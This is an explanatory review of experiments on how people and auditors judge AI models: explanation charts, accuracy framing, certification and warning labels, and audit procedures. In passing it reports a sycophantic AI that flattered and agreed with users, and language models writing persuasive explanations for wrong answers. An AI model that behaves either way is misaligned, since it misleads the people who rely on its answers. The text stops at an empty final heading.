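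### Explaining a biased model

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) used a model that recommended whether to approve loans and deserved little trust. In a test, it approved 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. Each of the 818 participants saw seven loan decisions with charts of how the applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex had contributed. Most participants had no expertise in machine learning, and data scientists might read the charts differently.

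In the first part of the study, 438 people saw one of six common types of chart. Those who understood the decisions better tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they noticed its bias. Each extra point on the comprehension test was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated indirect effect of comprehension on trust, through perceived bias, of −0.63. The direct effect was close to zero (+0.05).

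Since people who understand charts well may differ from others in many ways, the researchers also ran three controlled experiments:

- **Exact numbers.** Adding them to a chart that had left people to infer each feature's influence raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22. Trust fell by 0.26.
- **A fairer model.** The researchers trained a model to approve similar proportions of men and women, and of older and younger applicants. People trusted it more than the biased model, by 0.44 standard deviations, although it was slightly less accurate (79.0%, compared with 81.4%).
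- **A different display.** Two groups saw the biased model's decisions, one in a stripped-down chart and the other in a chart with extra graphs. Trust was 0.20 standard deviations higher with the extra graphs, while comprehension was almost the same.

Kaufman and colleagues report that chance would produce each of these differences in trust less than once in 1,000 times. But with groups of about 75 people, chance would produce a difference of at least 0.20 about 22% of the time, and one of at least 0.26 about 11% of the time. The analysis may have treated each person's seven answers as if they came from seven different people. The effect of the fairer model is large enough to remain convincing despite this problem, but the evidence that a different display can raise trust in a biased model is much weaker than it first appears.

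The exact numbers gave people real information about an unfair model, so any loss of trust they caused was warranted. Such a loss doesn't show that understanding a model generally makes people trust it less, since people trusted the fairer model more when they saw its decisions in the same kind of chart. The extra graphs showed how the model's output would change if the applicant's sex changed. This should have made the bias easier to see, so any increase in trust the graphs caused was unwarranted.

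Some participants made the opposite mistake. They saw sex and age listed among the fairer model's inputs in the charts and thought that it discriminated. A model can receive an applicant's sex and give it almost no weight, so the list alone was weak evidence of discrimination.

Participants' trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected the model to give them a loan or thought it would be right to refuse them one. These expectations were not randomly assigned, so trust may partly have caused them. Auditors should still be careful about asking people who stand to gain from a model whether its explanations are convincing.

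### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

The loan charts at least described how the model had reached its decisions, but a language model can write a plausible justification for a wrong answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with ordinary explanations.

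If an explanation would sound equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the explanation gives the reader no reason to trust the answer more. An explanation becomes evidence when someone checks its content. If the claims model recommends payment because "the invoice matches the damage in the photographs", the reviewer learns little from that sentence but a lot from opening the invoice and finding that it is for a different roof.

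### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large randomised experiments in which laypeople were told a model's accuracy and also saw how accurate it was in practice. Both stated and observed accuracy affected how much people said they trusted the model and how often they revised their predictions to match it. The effect of stated accuracy could also depend on the accuracy people observed.

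A reader who weighs evidence properly would show the same pattern. Suppose an adjuster reads that the claims model was right on 188 of 200 test claims, and then checks 14 new ones. If the model is right on 13 of them, she can combine the results:

(188 + 13) / (200 + 14) = 94%

Without the report, 13 right answers out of 14 would justify an estimate of only 87.5%, as in the earlier example. The stated figure should therefore noticeably change her estimate.

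If the model is right on only 10 of the 14 claims, combining those results with the report's still gives an estimate of 92.5%. But a model with 94% accuracy has less than a 1% chance of making four or more errors in 14 claims, so the adjuster should suspect that the reported figure doesn't apply to her claims, perhaps because her office handles more water damage. If she ignored the report, her estimate would be 11/16, or 69%. Her estimate should fall between 69% and 92.5%, depending on how similar she thinks the two sets of claims are. She isn't biased if she gives the report much less weight after four errors than after one.

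People may still overreact to an error that harmed them. In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust rose over time as people saw that an AI was accurate. But after people trusted the AI on a task where it did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less on the next task and performed worse themselves.

Some loss of trust is reasonable after an error, but it should usually be small. If an adjuster has seen the model get 47 of 50 claims right, one more error should lower her estimate of its accuracy from about 92% to 91%.

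Unlike an overall accuracy figure, the confidence an AI displays with each answer applies to a particular recommendation. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) that this displayed confidence can make people accept more of the AI's wrong advice.

### Accuracy rates and error rates

The reviewers could tell the manager that the model was right on 94% of claims or that it was wrong on 6%. A framing effect occurs when people react differently to two descriptions of the same facts. For example, people tend to rate meat more highly if its label says "75% lean" instead of "25% fat".

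Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, tested for this effect among 468 people who imagined choosing an AI system for an organisation. The system was for medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice, depending on the participant. Everyone chose among three options, and more accurate options were harder to understand:

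| System | Accuracy wording | Error wording | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% accuracy rate | 25% error rate | Full |
| B | 85% accuracy rate | 15% error rate | Partial |
| C | 95% accuracy rate | 5% error rate | None |

Half of the participants read the accuracy rates and the other half read the error rates. After choosing a system, they rated it on scales from 1 to 5. Those who had read accuracy rates gave ratings 0.18 points higher for trust and 0.17 points higher for competence. The effect on trust is statistically significant (*p* = 0.012) but small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in trust.

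The analysis of trust didn't adjust for which system people had chosen, but this probably doesn't explain the result. If anything, people who read accuracy rates chose slightly less accurate systems, which participants tended to trust less. A more serious concern is that the researchers excluded people who couldn't correctly recall which wording they had seen. The wording may have made little impression on the people excluded, so the effect on a typical reader could be smaller than the one reported.

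Hunsicker and colleagues had also expected people to choose more accurate systems when shown error rates instead of accuracy rates. Error rates make the options look further apart, since System C makes a third as many errors as System B but is right only about 1.1 times as often. Yet the wording had no significant effect on the choice (*p* = 0.23). The odds of preferring a more accurate system were 19% lower with the accuracy wording, but the margin of error ranges from 42% lower to 14% higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect in the predicted direction. It did detect a larger effect, as the odds of preferring accuracy were nearly twice as high for medicine as for hiring.

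Two earlier experiments that Hunsicker and colleagues describe did find an effect on behaviour. In one, people accepted more of an AI's suggestions if they had read that it was right 80% of the time than if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time. People given no figure accepted even more. In the other, people also accepted more advice from a tool described as correct in 8 out of 10 cases than from one described as incorrect in 2 out of 10.

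The results might depend on whether people can compare systems. People choosing among Systems A, B and C see the same wording for all three, so any negative impression left by error rates affects every option. In these experiments, people decided whether to accept a single AI's advice and had no other system to compare it with. If this explanation is right, framing could distort an audit more when one vendor advertises 94% accuracy and another reports a 5% error rate. The second vendor's model is better, at 95% accuracy, but its description draws attention to its failures. None of these experiments tested descriptions that mixed the two framings.

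The wording adds almost no information, because readers can subtract 94 from 100 themselves. A buyer might treat a vendor's choice of words as a hint about the vendor's confidence in the product, but an auditor's report shouldn't depend on such hints. People who expected a nearly perfect machine did learn from the 80% figure that it was wrong in one case out of five, so they had good reason to accept fewer of its suggestions than people who had received no figure.

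### Labels that certify an audit

Few members of the public could understand a technical audit, so some researchers have proposed summarising the result in a certification label, like the organic labels on food. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, a sample representative of the Swiss census. Labels raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address.

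Labels again raised trust in three later experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI, MyJob, would decide whether to interview them. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI. All participants rated their cognitive trust (e.g. "MyJob is competent") and affective trust (e.g. "MyJob cares about my well-being") on scales from 1 to 7.

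The label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points among the 128 participants in the first experiment and by 2.06 points among the 232 in the second. The margins of error don't overlap, so the gap probably isn't due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Both experiments recruited people through social media and personal messages. The third experiment recruited 846 people to resemble the United Kingdom's population in age, gender and ethnicity, and its label raised cognitive trust by about 0.8 points. Just under one point is therefore a better guess at the effect than two points.

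In the second experiment, a more detailed label raised cognitive trust by a further 0.55 points. The label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group, but not how well MyJob had met any of them. Readers learned what the certifier had checked, but that is little evidence that MyJob is good at choosing candidates.

Unlike the Swiss survey, the third experiment found no sign that labels affect trust more when the stakes are high. Some participants rated systems for job and degree applications, while others rated systems that recommend music and television series. Participants said the applications mattered more to them, but the label had about the same effect on trust in both cases.

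*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust, as well as research on online shops in which such seals raised it. The evidence that labels can raise trust is reasonably strong, but people don't respond to every label on every system.

### How much a label should change trust

In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, participants read that a panel of experts had checked the labelled system against the European criteria. If they believed this, they had good reason to trust the system more. How much more they should trust it depends on how well the certifier distinguishes good systems from bad ones.

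Suppose 60% of the systems on the market are good, and a careful certifier approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the certifier's label raises the probability that a system is good from 60% to 82%. If the certifier instead approves every company that pays the fee, the label shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), nearly half the participants raised concerns about subjectivity, including that companies might bribe the authority or trick the labelling system. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers can't reliably tell trustworthy systems from those that only appear responsible. It proposes independent certification based on the outcomes of using a system, not only on its outputs and benchmark scores. An insurer might then learn from a label whether customers had received the payments they were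 owed, which would be more useful than knowing that the vendor had an ethics policy.

Even an honest label adds no information for a reader who has already seen the evidence behind it. Suppose the manager reads that the claims model was right on 188 of 200 test claims, then sees a badge that the auditor awarded because of that test. If the badge makes her more confident in the model's accuracy, she is counting the same 200 claims twice.

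### Trust in systems without a label

The third experiment also tested whether a label on one system affects trust in another. Everyone rated two systems and read that some AI systems have a certification label. In one group, only the first system had a label, and in the other, neither did. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rating (1–7) | Label group, first system | Label group, second system | No-label group, first system | No-label group, second system |
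|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 5.06 | 3.92 | 4.27 | 4.21 |
| Affective trust | 4.69 | 3.53 | 3.75 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.03 | 3.40 | 3.32 |

In the label group, cognitive trust fell by more than a point between the first system and the second, mostly because the second system lacked the label's advantage. Comparing the second systems across the groups tests whether the label also harmed trust in the other system. Cognitive trust in the second system was 0.30 points lower in the label group, and intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. Affective trust was 0.13 points lower, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

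A missing label can be a good reason for doubt, depending on how many companies apply for one. With the careful certifier described above, and assuming that good and bad systems are equally likely to apply, the probability that an unlabelled system is good would be:

- 18% if every company applies
- 49% if half of them apply
- 58% if one in ten applies

When labels are rare, most unlabelled systems lack one because their vendors never applied, so people should trust these systems almost as much as before. Buyers would unfairly harm a small vendor that can't afford certification if they treated it as though it had failed.

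But this doesn't fully explain the experiment, because both groups read that the second system had no label. The label group had also read about the expert panel, which may have made certification seem more demanding and its absence more worrying. Or the second system may have looked worse next to a more impressive one, which would be a bias. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Auditors who review several models in a row should be aware that they might mark down an ordinary model because the previous one came with a certificate.

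### Labels that warn

A label can also give people a reason to trust a system less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal problem with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. They saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning about its impact.

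Both warnings lowered people's trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and their moral trust in it by slightly more, but they did not reduce the AI's influence on people. The simple notice had no significant effect on any rating.

The warnings were true and relevant, so the small response to them is a problem. Someone who learns that an adviser tends to agree with everyone should give less weight to its agreement. If an auditor adds a warning to a report and the manager's trust rating falls, the auditor can't assume that the manager will use the model more cautiously.

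### When a certified system fails

A label raises expectations that the system may not meet. The website OwnYourAI summarises research that compared certified and uncertified AI systems. Before using a system, people were slightly less vigilant if it was certified (3.67 versus 3.87). When a system performed unreliably, it fell further short of people's expectations and lost more of their trust if it was certified.

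A greater loss of trust after a labelled system fails doesn't show that people end up trusting it less than they would without the label, because they may have trusted it more to begin with. The lower vigilance is worrying either way, because people who check less will miss some of the errors that should reduce their trust.

Trust can reasonably fall further when a certified system fails than when an unassessed one does. In the earlier example, the certified system had an 82% chance of being good and the unassessed system had a 60% chance. Suppose both then fail in a way that happens to 5% of good systems and 50% of bad ones. The certified system's chance of being good should fall by 51 points, to 31%, and the unassessed system's by 47 points, to 13%.

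Trust in the certified system falls further because it started higher, but it should still end up higher than trust in the other system, since the certificate remains some evidence in its favour. If the failure convinces people that the certifier approves everything, the certificate is no longer evidence, and trust in both systems should end up at 13%. Trust in the certified system should fall below 13% only if people have reason to think that bad systems are more likely than good ones to be certified.

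## Whether the findings hold for professional auditors

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or paid online workers. They usually spent less than an hour with an invented system and lost nothing if they misjudged it. Auditors have more expertise, more time, colleagues to consult and something at stake. These differences don't all point the same way:

| What auditors have | How it could reduce bias | How it could increase bias |
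|---|---|---|
| Expertise | They recognise more errors | They can form a strong first impression, as trained people did in the insect study |
| Time | They can open the file or repeat a test | They get tired, or find more support for a wrong answer |
| Colleagues | Someone may notice what another missed | The first or most senior opinion can anchor the rest |
| Something at stake | They check more carefully | One alarming error may dominate, or they may defend an earlier verdict |
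| Experience of similar models | They know which faults are common | They may judge a new model by its predecessor |

Averaging colleagues' ratings may help an auditor less than expected, because it reduces random error but not a bias they all share. Suppose meeting a severe error last lowers each reviewer's rating by 0.3 points, and each rating also has random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging three independent ratings reduces the random error to 0.6 / √3, or about 0.35. But if all three reviewers saw the files in the same order, the bias still lowers their average by 0.3 points.

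### Data scientists and interpretability tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people whose work is close to an auditor's. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each also got one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

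The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a strange spike in the chart at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names.

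On average, participants found two or three of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust such tools too much. They base this on the problems participants missed and on what participants said, since the average score on the Jian trust scale was just below the midpoint both before and after the task. The study also had no group without the tools, so it doesn't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding problems.

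In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half were randomly assigned to see charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds considered it more ready than not. Someone might have thought the model was fine and blamed the odd chart on a faulty tool, but an auditor who suspected this should check before approving the model.

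More experienced participants gave lower deployment ratings. They were also less confident in the explanations and the model, though both correlations with experience were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners, like lay users, misused interpretability tools or trusted them too much.

### Whether practitioners find a hidden fault

A model can perform well in tests by relying on a shortcut. For instance, it might detect arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray instead of from the knee, and fail at a hospital that uses different tags. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people discover such shortcuts. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to assess models that identified dog breeds.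 Some of the models relied on a shortcut, and the researchers warned only some participants that this was possible.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
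| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because none led participants to clearly reject the faulty model. This is a demanding standard, since all three explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which might be enough to make an auditor look further. However, the training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. A rating of 3 is also neutral, and a busy manager could easily read it as permission to go ahead.

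Only participants who had both a warning and the concept-based explanation rated the faulty model below the midpoint. Concept-based explanations of this kind measure how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance, so they help most when the user already suspects the right concept. An auditor's experience could help here if she has learned from it which shortcuts to suspect.

In an earlier experiment, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants rejected a model with a scrambled top layer because it gave the wrong dog breeds, and rarely because its explanations looked wrong. Checking a model's answers is a sensible way to catch an inaccurate model, but it misses one that uses a shortcut to get the right answers. People who know less about the subject may also have to rely more on the explanations.

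### Evidence from people who assess for a living

Studies of professional AI auditors have mostly been interviews. *WeAudit* (2025) asked ten industry practitioners to judge the quality and usefulness of audit reports written by users. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), four e-commerce practitioners thought aloud for about an hour as they worked through records from AI-assisted audits. Such interviews can show what auditors need to know before acting on a finding, but they can't measure an order effect. Auditors may also not notice their own biases, just as people judging real and synthetic faces misreported how much they had relied on guidance.

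There are also few completed audits to study. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of AI systems as a whole, and found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals and that most had no external, independent auditor. No experiment appears to have randomly varied the order of errors, or any other irrelevant detail, shown to professional model auditors.

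Research on other professions offers some evidence about how expertise relates to trust in AI. Ohmoto, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, surveyed 55 Japanese professionals who assess children for autism. Participants watched two videos of a child drawing a triangle, saw an AI's assessment of the child's risk, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Trust was 0.046 points lower for each additional year of experience, and 0.171 points lower for each additional year of training that their profession required.

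The effect of experience is smaller than it looks. The analysis compares people of the same age, but experience and age usually rise together, and trust was 0.024 points higher for each year of age, though this could be chance. Someone ten years older with ten more years of experience would therefore be expected to trust the AI only about 0.2 points less. Lower trust also isn't necessarily better calibrated. The researchers chose two ambiguous cases, so the study provides little evidence of whether experienced professionals can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

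Participants who were more confident in their own assessment also trusted the AI more. This seems to conflict with Biswas and colleagues' finding that self-confident people delegate less. One possible explanation is that agreeing with the AI raised both participants' self-confidence and their trust in the AI. The analysis didn't account for agreement, so it can't rule this out.

The experiment with Greek teachers is still the strongest evidence that professional expertise doesn't remove bias. The teachers corrected a harsh grade less when it came from an AI, though they had little at stake.

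### Members of the public as auditors

Some audits involve people without technical training because they may notice harms that experts miss. In Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues' *Beyond Bias Detection* (2026), 110 online participants each assessed up to three of 13 public-sector AI systems. They read descriptions of the systems but had no outputs to test.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how risky a mistake by each system would be. On average, they gave 4.33 to a system for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 to one for optimising renewable energy. Their ratings also rose with the researchers' own severity ratings, but only by 0.14 points per point, so a system at the top of the researchers' five-point scale would score about 0.6 points higher than one at the bottom.

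The system being rated accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, while differences between participants accounted for about 33%. Jackson and colleagues interpret these stable differences as "principled subjectivity". Such differences may be welcome in a public consultation, where people's values are part of what the organisers want to learn. But when an audit ends in a single verdict, that verdict could depend more on who the auditors are than on which system they rate.

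In 81.5% of responses, participants selected at least one group that the researchers thought the system might harm. But they chose from a list, so guessing could also produce a high rate. For example, someone who ticked three boxes at random on a list of 12 groups, four of which were correct, would pick at least one correct group about 75% of the time. On average, participants identified 51.6% of the expected groups, which is a more informative figure. It is still an imperfect measure of accuracy, because participants may have been right about some groups that the researchers had left out.

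### Marking errors along the way

Auditors record the mistakes they see a model make and may write out the correct answers, which could make the mistakes easier to remember. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested whether giving such feedback changes people's opinion of a system.

In the first experiment, 107 online participants checked 90 images in which an AI had supposedly marked human faces with boxes. All said whether each result was right, and some also had to correct the boxes. The AI was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds.

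Honeycutt and colleagues' results don't support their abstract's conclusion that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Correcting the boxes had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy. Participants who corrected them differed only in having a more negative view of how the AI had changed over time, and that result was barely significant. The team's 2020 experiment did find lower trust and accuracy estimates, but the new analysis reuses data from it, so the two aren't independent.

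In two further experiments, 144 online participants and 94 computing students checked whether an AI had correctly identified passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the AI's answers, and others also edited the list of words behind each answer. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy.

In all three experiments, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy changed although its actual accuracy stayed at 80%. Estimates fell between the first and last rounds of the face task and rose during both text tasks. The researchers varied the order of the batches in the last experiment, so one unusual sequence can't explain the rise. Some movement towards 80% would be sensible as people see more cases. Still, an auditor who records only an overall impression at the end of the day may reach a different estimate from one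 who records it after the first batch, even if the model's performance doesn't change.

### Financial auditors and machine specialists

Researchers have studied financial auditors in more controlled conditions. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave the accounts of a fictional insurer to 98 audit managers, who had about seven years' experience on average. The insurer had set aside $560 million for claims, but a specialist at the managers' own firm calculated that it needed $588 million. The researchers randomly described the specialist as a human team or an AI system, and supplied either a brief or a detailed report.

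After the brief report, managers proposed adding $19.2 million on average if the specialist was human and $12.8 million if it was an AI. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about $13 million. After the detailed report, the averages were $15.7 million for the human and $16.7 million for the AI. Commerford and Holman infer that managers judge the evidence when they have enough detail, and otherwise rely on its source. The evidence for this is weak, because an ordinary two-sided test of whether detail changed the gap would give a *p*-value of about 0.09.

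The gap after the brief report is hard to justify. The AI and the human team reached the same conclusion from the same assumptions, and managers considered the AI at least as well approved by their firm. This suggests that professionals can judge the same evidence differently even when the task is familiar.

The comparison with model audits is limited because the AI in this experiment provided evidence about a client's accounts, whereas in a model audit the AI is what the auditor examines. A financial auditor who discounts the AI's warning out of aversion to AI is more lenient towards the client, but the same aversion is likely to make a model auditor harsher on the model. Financial auditors also have detailed professional standards and a threshold for how large an error must be to matter, which many model auditors lack. The experiment most resembles a model audit when the auditor uses one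 AI to help examine another and must decide how much weight to give the assisting AI's findings.

### Incentives

An auditor can also give the wrong verdict without misjudging anything. Suppose she earns $100,000 a year from a developer and expects that failing its model would raise her chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. A failing verdict would then cost her an expected $30,000 next year. If she passes the model knowing that it should fail, the cause is a conflict of interest rather than a cognitive bias.

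Conflicts of interest and cognitive biases need different remedies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between industry and audit roles, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures could make an auditor more willing to report what she believes, but they wouldn't stop a severe error in the last file from affecting that belief.

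Developers who evaluate their own models have an even more direct conflict of interest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers recommend third-party evaluations for this reason, while some developers claim they can test their models more effectively because they know them better. Both could be right, in which case an independent auditor would need enough access and help from the developer to find faults an insider would know to look for.

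Incentives and biases can be hard to separate, because someone who hopes that a model will pass may sincerely find the favourable evidence more convincing. There was a hint of this in the loan study. An experiment could separate the two by randomly varying who pays the auditors and asking for both a public verdict and a private estimate of the model's accuracy, with a reward for accurate estimates. If payment from the developer changed only the verdict, the auditors would be knowingly slanting their reports, but if it also changed the private estimate, it would be affecting their judgement.

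## Procedures that reduce distortion in an audit

An insurer can't remove its reviewers' biases, but it can arrange an audit so that those biases affect the verdict less or at least become visible. The table lists seven steps in the order a team would take them. Steps marked "Reasoning only" make sense given what experiments show about bias, but nobody appears to have tested them as remedies in a model audit.

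| Step | Bias it targets | Evidence that it works | Cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the question and the pass threshold | Confirmation bias | Reasoning only | Time to agree on the rules | Someone changes the threshold after seeing results |
| Draw cases at random and shuffle them for each reviewer | Order effects | Reasoning only | More preparation | Ratings still depend on where the errors came |
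| Have reviewers answer before they see the model's answer | Anchoring, automation bias | Trials with mixed results | Reviewers must work out every case | First answers are careless, or reviewers drop them without giving a reason |
| Hide the model's name and headline accuracy | Effects of labels and earlier opinions | Indirect, from experiments on stated accuracy | Reviewers temporarily lose useful information | Reviewers can guess which model it is |
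| Collect the three trust ratings separately | A general impression that colours every answer | Indirect, from weak links between trust and behaviour | A few minutes per reviewer | Every reviewer gives the same score three times |
| Compare the ratings with measured accuracy | Overconfidence and underconfidence | Reasoning only | Someone must establish the correct answers | Nobody can explain a large gap |
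| Report the uncertainty | Too much faith in one number | Reasoning only | A longer report | The manager remembers only the headline figure |

### Rules and samples

A reviewer has less room to favor a model she likes if the team writes down beforehand what counts as an error and who settles doubtful cases. Suppose the insurer will approve the claims model only if the test rules out an accuracy below 90%. With 188 right answers out of 200, the plausible range starts at 89.8%, so the model fails. With 189, it would start at 90.4%, and the model would pass. A reviewer who likes the model now has a reason to recheck a borderline error, and she probably won't recheck the borderline successes.

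An unforeseen fault can still justify rejecting a model that meets the passing threshold. The report should then give the fault as the reason and keep the threshold unchanged, so that the manager can see which part of the verdict the auditors decided after seeing the results.

A random sample stops the vendor or the reviewers from choosing convenient claims, but it may contain few expensive ones. If 5% of claims exceed $50,000, a random 200 will include only about ten of them. The team could instead draw 100 claims at random from each group and weight the results. If the model is right on 96 of the small claims and 80 of the large ones, its estimated accuracy across all claims is

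0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 80% = 95.2%

Without the weights, the figure would be 88%, which is too low because large claims make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the insurer's work.

Each reviewer should get the files in a different random order. A severe error may still affect a reviewer who sees it last, but it won't push all the ratings in the same direction. Three reviewers are too few to show whether order still affects the ratings, so a company that audits many models should keep the records and analyse them together.

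### Reminding reviewers that AI can be wrong

The easiest way to prepare reviewers is to warn them that the AI can make errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on which of two cell colours was more common. An AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all of the same kind. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

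| Experiment | Participants | Message | Errors with message | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 175 | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 198 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | 243 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning helps, but the third used the same warning as the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, although the two groups that read these messages didn't differ significantly.

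In the third experiment, participants then classified more samples without the AI. On the kind of sample the AI had misclassified, the error rate was 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for those who hadn't, and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to copy the AI's mistake, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had worked alone. But the direct test of the warning is to compare the warned and unwarned groups, and they didn't differ significantly.

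Estimating the error rate accurately didn't protect people either. In the first experiment, those who had received no message gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, compared with an actual 17%), yet they followed its wrong recommendations most often. Including a warning takes almost no effort, so an auditor may as well do it, but shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

### Showing reviewers known errors

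A more specific approach is to show reviewers some of the model's mistakes before they judge it. In *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022) asked 289 online participants with no expertise in machine learning whether they would recommend a system that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Everyone read that the system was 89% accurate and saw four examples, which highlighted the words that had influenced each decision. For some participants, the highlights showed that the system repeatedly treated "recommend" as a sign of a negative review, while for others the highlighted mistakes had no pattern.

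People who saw the pattern were less willing to recommend the system, and more of them cited the highlighted words as their reason. In a second experiment, with 277 people, fewer of those who had seen the pattern chose this system over a slightly less accurate one. This result is useful because evaluators can use a repeated mistake to predict where a system is likely to fail. Seeing the pattern had no significant effect on trust ratings in either experiment, so an auditor who collected only ratings could have missed the change.

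Participants who saw four examples that the system had classified wrongly trusted it less than those who saw four correct ones. Their reaction is harder to defend, because a system with 89% accuracy would get all four wrong in a random set of four reviews less than once in 5,000 tries. Either someone had picked the examples or the stated accuracy was false. An auditor who shows reviewers known errors should say how she chose them and how common they are.

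### A debugging exercise that didn't help

Reviewers could also practise finding errors. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on eight of every ten. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise. They examined the AI's answers on eight other reviews and the words it had highlighted, corrected what they thought was wrong, and then learned what they had missed.

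The exercise didn't improve participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy, which stayed at about six reviews in ten. Their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time before the exercise and 28% after. They also became worse at knowing when to switch. Their relative AI reliance (switching when only the AI was right) fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and their relative self-reliance (keeping their answer when only they were right) fell from 0.64 to 0.61. After the exercise, the two measures added up to 0.91, below the 1 expected from random switching.

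He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. But the practice exercise may have given participants good reason to rely on it less. The AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews, and participants received no other feedback about its accuracy. Anyone who treated the exercise as a fair sample would have expected the AI to be right only about half the time.

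The exercise may not have caused the decline, either. A control group judged the same eight reviews without the debugging or the feedback, and the changes in reliance didn't differ significantly between the groups. The session lasted 51 minutes on average, so fatigue may have caused the decline instead. He et al. also tried three orders for the practice reviews, including good to bad and bad to good, and found no significant difference.

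A company that wants to train its reviewers this way should tell them the model's real error rate, or use practice cases with the same share of errors as real cases. It should also test the reviewers afterwards on new cases, because they could find the exercise convincing and still get worse at reviewing.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

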